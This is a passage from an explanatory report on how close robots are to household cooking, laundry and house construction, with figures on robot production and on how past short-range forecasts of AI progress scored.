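Many robots do all this without a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, roboticist Benjie Holson explains that touch sensors are far less advanced than cameras and more delicate. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots, puts cameras on the robot's wrists instead. When its robot spreads peanut butter, it estimates the force from camera images of the knife denting the bread. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid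 robot maker Figure, describes a robot with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips.

### Epoch AI's grades

Epoch AI sorted 14 tasks into five grades of readiness.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task, and core abilities are unproven even in controlled settings | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
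| Significant limits in lab | Robots have individual skills, but with severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value | Picking items in a warehouse |

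For the cooking task, a robot has to make a salad, a pasta dish and a simple sandwich such as a BLT. It must do the peeling and chopping itself, though it may use ordinary appliances. It must also learn new recipes of the same kinds from fewer than ten demonstrations, so a robot that can make spaghetti bolognese should quickly learn carbonara. It doesn't have to cook as reliably well as a person, as long as it doesn't badly overcook the pasta and rarely drops things.

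By February, robots had cooked shrimp, made an omelette and made a peanut butter sandwich. Professional chefs, one of them with two Michelin stars, were using a robot called Zippy to cook meat on a hot plate, but people peeled and cut the ingredients first. Apart from specialised machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations. Zippy worked at about 60% of human speed, so speed was not the obstacle.

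Cooking got a low grade partly because this definition is strict. Epoch AI acknowledges that there were more demonstrations of cooking than of furniture assembly, which got the same grade. Cooking would probably have earned a higher grade if the task had been to make one familiar dish from prepared ingredients. But the requirement to learn new recipes is reasonable, because people who want a robot cook mostly want it to make more than one dish.

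Laundry was two grades higher. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and one of its models had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help. Robots that tidied bedrooms were less dependable. A Physical Intelligence model trained on data from about 104 homes could put clothes in a basket and make a bed in homes it had not seen, but often not on the first try. A robot from Galaxea AI followed 78% of its bed-making instructions correctly in a controlled setting.

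Robots have had their best laundry results with the most uniform items. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reported in December that a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. It succeeded 99.5% of the time at 68% of a person's pace. Mistakes are also easier to undo in laundry than in cooking, because a robot can shake out a badly folded towel and start again.

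### Robot foundation models and transfer

Most of these robots run on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. A common kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler" and produces movements of the robot's joints or grippers. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, typically plans one second of movement at a time, carries out the first third or half of it, and then plans again from new images.

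*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a model already trained on text and images and trained it further to produce robot actions directly. Such a model has already learned what a teapot is for, so its robot training can focus on how to lift one. To teach a robot a task, people usually operate it by remote control, often hundreds of times, and developers train the model to imitate them.

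Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones to compare an adapted foundation model with models trained for single tasks. The foundation model did at least as well on nearly every task.

Chatbots' knowledge is less useful to robots than one might expect, because knowing the steps for making tea is easier than carrying them out. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of vision-language-action models, which control robots. On tasks that the robot model could do alone, adding a supervisor made the results worse, though the best supervisors made them only slightly worse. They helped on tasks that it couldn't do alone.

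Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck to be transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. A warehouse robot can work with little transfer because the owner can design the building around it. A home robot has to cope when someone buys a different frying pan or leaves the dishwasher half full, because its owner doesn't want to retrain it each time.

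Small changes to a task can make it much harder for a robot to learn. Google DeepMind trained a robot to lace shoes, and it succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000. Holson says that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. If so, a skill that takes three days of recording for one table would need a month of recording to work on many tables, and most of a year for the next step.

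Food robots still need far more than ten demonstrations to learn a recipe. Chef Robotics' *Building a General-Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation (Part 2)* (2026) describes a robot that learned from a little over 25 hours of demonstrations to fill a burrito bowl with ordinary utensils in under two minutes. If each demonstration took two minutes, that is about 750 demonstrations. The company also used 26 hours of demonstrations to teach a robot to assemble burgers, and reports that the robot completed the whole burger 75% of the time.

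### What changed between April and December 2026

Physical Intelligence released its robot model π0.7 in April and tested it on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used several of these coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a person.

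This is a promising way to teach recipes, since talking is easier than operating a robot by remote control. The model also transferred its laundry-folding skill to a different robot, a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded as often as experienced human operators using those arms for the first time. It can make espresso too, but it had training data for that, so it hasn't passed Wozniak's test.

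Businesses still have to do a lot of training for each job. In October Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers, including several that work with food. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says they all followed much the same process: collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next.

Generalist, another developer of robot models, reported faster learning. In August it showed a model called GEN-1.5 attempting a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. In another test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana (华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*). Generalist's previous model had raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%.

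Generalist's method uses one demonstration, well under Epoch AI's limit of ten, but the demonstrations show fragments of a task rather than whole recipes. Ten minutes of cooking is at least 50 times as long as each demonstration. Generalist compares the method to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do, so the method may not help with a skill the model lacks.

Figure published the best evidence of transfer in September. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots running its Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An otherwise identical model that had not been broadly trained on recordings of human activity succeeded in 9%.

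According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had trained the model on all three chores elsewhere. Earlier versions had needed data from the places where they would work (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*), so this is a large advance in about a year. However, a robot that cooked dinner with 56% reliability would fail about three nights a week, and Figure ran the test itself and chose chores that involve no heat, blades or deadlines.

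The Chinese company GigaAI has come closer to a household meal. In June its SeeLight S1 robot fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that this happened in a model apartment, where the robots had learned their chores in less than a month of on-site training. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the robot could make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen, and reheating chicken avoids most of the difficulties of cooking it. People who tried the robots at home reported that tidying four books could take more than five minutes and that the robot sometimes spilled water when reaching for a mug.

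### How to read a video of a robot cooking

On 16 November, Alexander Koch, the founder of Tau Robotics, posted a video of one of the company's humanoid robots making him a burger. In one uncut take, the robot unpacks bags, prepares the ingredients, cooks, assembles the burger and tidies up. This is a wider range of kitchen work than in any of the demonstrations above. However, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) points out that a remote human operator was guiding the robot's AI.

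The video shows that the robot's arms and hands are good enough to make a burger. It is much weaker evidence about the AI, because the operator could have made any of the hard decisions. Tau's cleaning service charges $30 an hour, and one trained operator controls each robot in real time while AI helps with balance and movement, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Each hour of cleaning therefore still takes an hour of human work. A competitor, Gatsby, offers cleaning with no live operator for $150 a visit, roughly what a human cleaning service charges.

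Koch labelled the footage as running at four times normal speed. A robot that seems to work at a person's speed in such a video works at a quarter of that speed, and any hesitation looks a quarter as long as it was.

An uncut video shows a whole attempt without edits, but the robot may have failed many times before it. A robot that succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts, on average, to produce a perfect video. By the method Kalra and Paddock applied to self-driving cars, a viewer would need to see a robot succeed 29 times in a row to be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 90% of the time (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%).

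The table compares the household demonstrations from 2026.

| Demonstration | What was new to the robot | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, air fryer | Cooking with an air fryer | Talked it through each step in the successful early attempts | Completed only part of the task when first working alone |
| Figure, three chores | The homes and objects | Set up each trial | 56% success |
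| GigaAI, breakfast | Little, since it had trained on site | Trained it in the apartment | One meal, with no success rate reported |
| Tau, burger | Not reported | Guided it remotely | One burger, with no success rate reported |

A published success rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cited Stanford's AI Index as reporting that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. The 44% failure rate from the company Figure covers only three chores that it had trained for, so the two numbers don't show that failures halved between spring and autumn.

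Independent tests would help, but they are laborious because someone has to reset a real kitchen after every attempt. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends head-to-head tournaments between models, since these need fewer trials. A tournament can show which robot is better, but not whether any is good enough to cook. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a less laborious test in November, using a simulated robot. Each language model practises a task five times and then attempts it in ten scenes with different rooms and lighting. This directly measures transfer to new scenes, although success in simulation may not carry over to real food.

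Epoch AI's grade for cooking still looks right. Progress since February has mostly been in learning from less instruction and working in unfamiliar homes, which were the two weakest points. But none of these robots has chopped a salad and boiled pasta on its own in an unfamiliar kitchen. Holson's experience suggests that this may not take long. In September 2025 he set 15 household challenges that he expected to take up to a year and a half, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 within about three months. He cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. But the robot's success rate on those challenges averaged only about 52%, and he expects reliability to take much longer than the first successful video.

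### Machines that cook a fixed menu

Restaurants can automate cooking without solving any of this. *Chinese Companies Are Unleashing AI-Powered Robo-Chefs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a stir-fry machine sold by the Chinese company Oak Deer Robotics. The machine has an ingredient dispenser and a robotic wok that reaches 300°C. The company reportedly has machines in more than 4,000 stores. The ingredients always arrive in the same place, so the machine doesn't need to find an onion or hold it still.

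A fixed process can also be much faster than a person. The American food company Wonder has a machine called the Infinite Kitchen that makes 500 burrito bowls, salads and poke bowls an hour, compared with 30 to 45 for a worker, according to PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026). That is about one bowl every seven seconds, while Chef Robotics' more flexible robot takes up to two minutes. The comparison with a worker leaves out the work of preparing and loading ingredients, so it overstates how much labour the machine saves.

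Wonder plans to install 50 to 100 of these machines in 2027, so cooks in chain restaurants could lose work to machines well before any robot can make dinner in a stranger's home. Such losses would be poor evidence that HLMI is near, because the machines work by removing the variety that a general-purpose robot has to handle.

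## Building a house, and the step from desk work to physical work

Restaurants can automate a fixed menu because they can arrange the kitchen around the machine, but builders can't arrange a building site that way because it changes every day. Building a house also takes months and mixes office work with many physical trades, so it is a good test of how much an AI's desk skills would help it with physical work.

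### From design to inspection

| Stage | What an AI agent can help with at a desk | What happens on site |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawing plans, calculating loads, checking rules | Surveying robots and drones can measure the plot |
| Permits | Filling in forms, answering queries | Nothing, but an official must approve |
| Purchasing | Comparing quotes, ordering, planning deliveries | People unload and store the materials |
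| Groundwork | Planning the dig | Autonomous excavators can dig, and people lay and join the pipes |
| Frame and walls | Listing and sizing the parts | Machines can lay bricks or print concrete walls, and people do most of the rest |
| Roof | Designing the trusses | Cranes lift the trusses, and people fix them and lay the covering |
| Wiring and plumbing | Planning circuits and pipe runs | People do it, and no robot has shown the whole job |
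| Finishing | Scheduling the trades | Machines can spray and sand drywall, and people fit doors and kitchens |
| Inspection | Comparing photographs with the plans | Drones can take pictures, and an official signs off |

The first three stages are mostly desk work, but an agent can't finish them alone because a person or company has to own the land, sign the contracts and take responsibility for the design. An agent can prepare a permit application in an hour instead of a week, but that doesn't shorten the wait for the authority to review it.

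Robots on building sites mostly handle single steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), the Epoch AI assessment that gave cooking its low grade. Rivière and Denain argue that fully automating even these steps would be major progress, because construction productivity has barely grown in decades and the United States is short hundreds of thousands of skilled workers.

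Groundwork suits machines well because an excavator already supplies the force, so replacing the driver takes only sensors and a controller. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Built Robotics runs autonomous excavators and pile-drivers on building sites. Mining companies have gone further and use thousands of autonomous trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu. The work left to people is mostly at the end of the machine's reach: laying and joining buried pipe and cable, tying steel reinforcing bars, and catching, aligning and bolting the beams that a crane lowers.

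McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* reports that some builders use purpose-built robots for bricklaying and concreting. The speed of such a machine overstates the labour it saves. Suppose a robot lays 300 bricks an hour and a bricklayer lays 100, but two people have to load the robot and finish the corners. Output per person is then 150 bricks an hour, which is 1.5 times the bricklayer's rate, not three times. If brickwork takes 15% of the labour in a house, the robot saves a third of that, or 5% of the total.

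The same limit applies to 3D-printed houses. The printer deposits concrete in layers to make the walls, but crews still install the roof, windows, pipes and wiring. Two other kinds of machine each take over one part of one trade: layout robots mark the floor plan on the slab, and drywall machines cover and smooth the joints between boards.

Carpentry is much further from automation. Rivière and Denain use flat-pack furniture assembly as a test of carpentry, and give the task their lowest grade. In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position for a simple shelf. It worked with only one type of plank, the last plank needed special handles, and a person drove all the screws. A carpenter framing a house also has to deal with warped timber and fix the previous crew's mistakes.

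Wiring may be harder still, because cables bend unpredictably. Factories assemble most wire harnesses (the bundles of cable inside cars and appliances) by hand, and Binder calls this kind of work the one real holdout in factory automation. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. That is impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables, but the sockets are easy to reach. By February, no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a desktop computer's case. An electrician has to thread cable through holes in a wall frame, often while lying down or on a ladder.

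### One mistake in a thousand

Small error rates add up over a long job. If a robot does each step correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, then over 1,000 steps it makes one error on average and has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of making none.

The result improves a lot if the robot notices and repairs its mistakes. If it fixes nine in ten, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of completing the job without one rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90%. In general:

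chance of no lasting error = (1 − error rate × share of errors not repaired)^(number of steps)

| Steps | Errors per step | Errors repaired | Chance of no lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | None | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9 in 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1% | None | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9 in 10 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9 in 10 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99 in 100 | 90% |

Repairing nine in ten errors leaves the same number as making a tenth as many, and it is often easier. Automatic screwdriving stations, for example, detect a crossed thread from the twisting force. Binder relies on such repairs when he argues that a factory process that works 99.9% of the time is good enough if the AI recognises and handles the exceptions.

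Mistakes are harder to fix on a building site, because each stage covers up the one before. A plumber can tighten a leaking joint in a minute while the wall is open, but the same repair takes days once tiles cover it. A misplaced pipe under a concrete slab is even harder to fix. Inspectors therefore look at pipes and wiring before the walls close. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would together miss only 1%. But if the robot that did the work also checks it, using the same cameras and model, it will tend to miss the same errors it missed while working.

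The 37% figure is also based on a stricter standard than human builders meet. New houses usually have small defects, such as a door that sticks, and still count as successes. The important measure is the rate of serious errors that nobody finds in time, which can't be determined from a robot's general success rate.

### Getting a house built

An AI could manage the construction of a house long before it could do the physical work itself. Like a general contractor, it would hire the trades, order materials, schedule the work, check it and pay the bills. The workers could wear cameras to show the AI the site and earpieces to hear its instructions.

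This would be a real achievement in management, not in physical work. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, listed running a profitable vending machine among the useful tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but building a house involves far more suppliers, disputes and delays than running a vending machine.

Counting the hours people work on site shows whether an AI only managed the construction of a house or also did the physical work. Suppose a house takes 3,000 hours of manual work under a human contractor and 2,700 under an AI, because crews wait less and redo less. The AI has automated the contractor's job and made the crews about 11% more productive, but nine-tenths of the manual work remains. A report that "an AI built a house" could describe this case or one with no human workers. Managing the crews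 would fit the AGI definitions that leave out physical work, while high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires building the house without human workers.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts a rapid expansion of physical production in three stages, beginning with AI-directed human labour, followed by fully autonomous robot factories. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of early dates for robots, agrees about the order. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he and Cotra discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this would become possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would tolerate it.

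### Why physical skill might follow quickly

If AI becomes better than experts at all desk work, it will also be better than experts at robotics research. It could design robots and write their control software, which would extend the research feedback loop described earlier to machines. One reader of Binder's essay pointed out that building better simulators is work for programmers and physicists, so AI could help robots practise in simulation well before AGI.

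Binder goes further and argues that an AI able to do all remote work could probably learn to operate robots directly. People already fly drones, perform surgery and drive machines from a distance, so remote work includes a good deal of physical control. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and an AI could copy what it learned on one machine to all the others.

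He also tries to measure how much of the work is physical. He takes the occupations that an economy would need to keep making its own robots, chips, factories and power plants, and breaks them into tasks using O*NET, a database of American occupations. The tasks divide as follows, weighted by the number of workers.

| Type of task | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | More than half |
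| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and looking | 8% |
| Moving about and using hands | 33% |

About half of the hands-on work takes place in factories, where engineers can remove much of the variety. Another 32% is outdoor work, and 18% is maintenance and repair. These last two categories therefore make up only about 11% and 6% of the total.

These shares understate the remaining problem, because even if a robot does 99% of a job, a person still has to be there to do the rest. Lee's examples are a mine in Chile and a crawl space where someone has to connect a fibre-optic cable. Cotra suggested that a largely automated civilisation might need only thousands of human workers. Lee thought it would need tens of millions, because the leftover tasks are spread across the world.

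Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether robots mainly lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra thinks brains are the larger problem, in which case smarter AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal when cut, and a person can work for decades, but a robot isn't worth owning if its elbow motor fails every week.

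Remotely controlled robots offer some evidence on whether the hardware is good enough. If a person can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is adequate for that job and only the AI is missing. Binder points to large collections of recordings of people working this way, using grippers much simpler than a hand. He adds that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, farm, weld and work in construction. But he notes that the recordings mostly show light household and tabletop tasks, and few show the tool use or heavy force that building requires. He expects that mounting tools directly on the robot's arm will avoid this problem.

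Construction is the least developed part of Binder's case. He thinks the remaining work is coarse and heavy enough for machines, but says he has not graded the tasks one by one, as a rigorous answer would require. He is also thinking of warehouses and power plants, which builders can standardise much more than houses. A useful experiment would be to have an electrician wire a whole house using a remote-controlled robot. If she could, automating her work would be mostly a software problem, and better AI might solve it quickly.

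### Moravec's paradox

Many sceptics start from the computer scientist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers were already good at things people find difficult, such as mathematics and chess, but worse than a one-year-old child at seeing and moving. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes him and argues that the contrast has grown in the past few years, partly because AI research gets more resources than robotics. AI's progress in mathematics this year has increased the contrast further.

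Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both extremely well without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are probably not very good at it. If he is right, outperforming mathematicians is a fairly low standard for a machine, and meeting it is little evidence of when the machine will match a plumber.

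AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the pattern comes from the examples people choose. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, are boring, and so are tasks that are hopeless for both. If people discuss only the remaining tasks, human and machine difficulty will seem to be opposites even if they aren't. This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, but the robot results can support the case for a lag in physical work without it.

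Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* offers an explanation that makes a quick step from desk work to physical work more plausible. It argues that today's leading AI systems use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so the brain must have better algorithms for whatever it still does better. If that is right, the obstacle is an undiscovered algorithm, and AI that surpasses human researchers might discover it. The paradox explains why physical skills have come last so far, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how long those skills will take once AI does the research.

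### Slow lessons, materials and permission

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out that robots lack data on touch, motion and physical contact, while language models learned from trillions of words and word fragments. How serious this shortage is depends on how long each attempt at a task takes. A grasp lasts a second or two, so a thousand robot arms that each tried one every five seconds, for 20 hours a day, would make 14.4 million attempts daily. Binder therefore expects brute force to work well for basic dexterity.

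Mistakes in building take longer to discover. Engineers commonly test concrete's strength 28 days after pouring, and a badly sealed roof may not leak until its first winter. If a method needs five rounds of correction and each takes a year to reveal its faults, the work takes five years, however intelligent the builder is. Better simulation would shorten this, but someone has to check the simulation against real buildings. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that stories of very fast robotics progress rarely specify which problems a superintelligent AI would have to solve, and just assume that it could solve them.

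Getting materials and permission also takes time. A humanoid that works beside people is heavy and can fall on them. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) treats safety as a condition for using humanoids in places such as care homes. An AI can prepare the evidence for a regulator, but testing the robot still takes the same number of hours.

Technology that works can also spread slowly for practical reasons. About six years before his conversation with Cotra, Lee watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee blames some combination of reliability, repairs and thin profit margins, and doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough. Brooks similarly argues that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude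 harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. But a chip factory would have a much stronger reason to automate than a lunch service. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt such systems within a couple of years once they are capable enough.

### How fast factories could make the robots

Unlike software, which can be copied in seconds, each robot has to be manufactured. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but they don't expect that pace to last, because production started from a tiny base and was mostly for research and marketing.

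The tightest limit on producing humanoid robots is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, the world could produce about 500,000 humanoids a year. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Rivière remarks that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. Building one robot per job at that rate would take 14 years. Robots with very dexterous hands, which many building trades may need, could each use three times as many reducers.

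Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, and that money is no obstacle. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. In past emergencies, such as the Second World War, demand raised annual growth factors by roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times, but the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. They conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5–10 million. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and about 40,000 people to build them.

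Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year is a slow start. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does 6.7 hours of human work, a little less than one worker's shift. If factories made 10 million robots in 2031 and doubled their output every year after that, the total would pass one billion during 2037, about ten years after the breakthrough, assuming none wore out.

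This calculation leaves out much of what could speed things up. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots that build more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, so annual doubling is not an outlandish assumption. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The forum user who reposted it objected that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, more slowly than AI algorithms do. It forecasts that physical growth will start later and proceed more slowly than the acceleration in AI research.

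### Published dates for physical work

Forecasts for physical milestones are scarcer than those for AGI, and they differ even more.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 19 forecasters | Robots on sale can build a personal computer unaided | August 2030 |
| Unnamed experts | A robot makes coffee in three unfamiliar homes without a mistake | 2034 (median) |
| Cotra | AI could sustain and expand itself with no people | More likely than not by early 2036, possibly by 2031 |
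| Lee | The same | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. The coffee date is weak evidence because *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), an investor's note, doesn't identify the experts. Still, it falls only two years before Cotra's date for AI that could run mines, power plants and chip factories on its own. Someone who accepts both dates has to believe that the later steps will come very fast, as they might if AI were designing the robots by then.

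On building work, Construction Briefing covers a report claiming that large-scale use of humanoid robots could be only a decade away, which it finds surprisingly soon. The chief executive of Neura Robotics expects robots to take over every physical task within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, but he has a commercial interest because his company sells robots. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel about robotics and AGI in separate waves. The panel's 2050 date covers only non-physical work, so it doesn't apply to builders.

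Unlike HLMI, Cotra's milestone requires the robots, mines and factories to exist. A shortage of robots would delay HLMI only if it kept each robot too expensive to undercut human workers. If AI surpassed experts at desk work in 2029, and cheap, reliable robots could match every manual trade three years later, the AI Futures Project's milestone for cognitive work would arrive in 2029 and HLMI in about 2032. On the production figures above, the billionth robot would be built in about 2042, or somewhat sooner if factories had already expanded by 2032. If the robots took 15 years to master the trades instead of three, the cognitive milestone would still arrive in 2029, but HLMI would move to 2044 and the billionth robot might not be built until the 2050s.

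## How short-range forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasts of when AGI or robot builders will arrive can't be checked for years, but many forecasts of AI progress one to four years ahead already can be. Since 2022, several groups have collected such forecasts and compared them with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

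The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four things AI later did.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
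| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong about all four. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all of them. Because they were related, the chance may not have been far below 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome and therefore the upper limit for all four together. Even a 2.3% chance would make this a bad miss, but a well-calibrated forecaster occasionally makes one.

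The participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert predicted nearly twice as much. The actual figure was 0.01 million tonnes.

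Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, the typical individual in either group did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

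The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions suited these rules, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also pools all subjects, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the AI results. It does suggest that forecasters should have a specific reason to depart from a trend.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

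Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand a year later. It recruited most of its 421 forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were unusually confident that AI would advance quickly. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

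| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
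| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for benchmarks were good overall. The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was nearly perfect, but it combined the answers of two groups that both missed. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. Their forecasts were about 30 points too low. Respondents who answered after the announcement overreacted, and their median was about 10 points too high.

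On Cybench, some forecasters had not extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had expected the same growth from the correct starting point, their median would have been about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from unexpectedly fast growth. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents who explained their reasoning expected it to double or triple.

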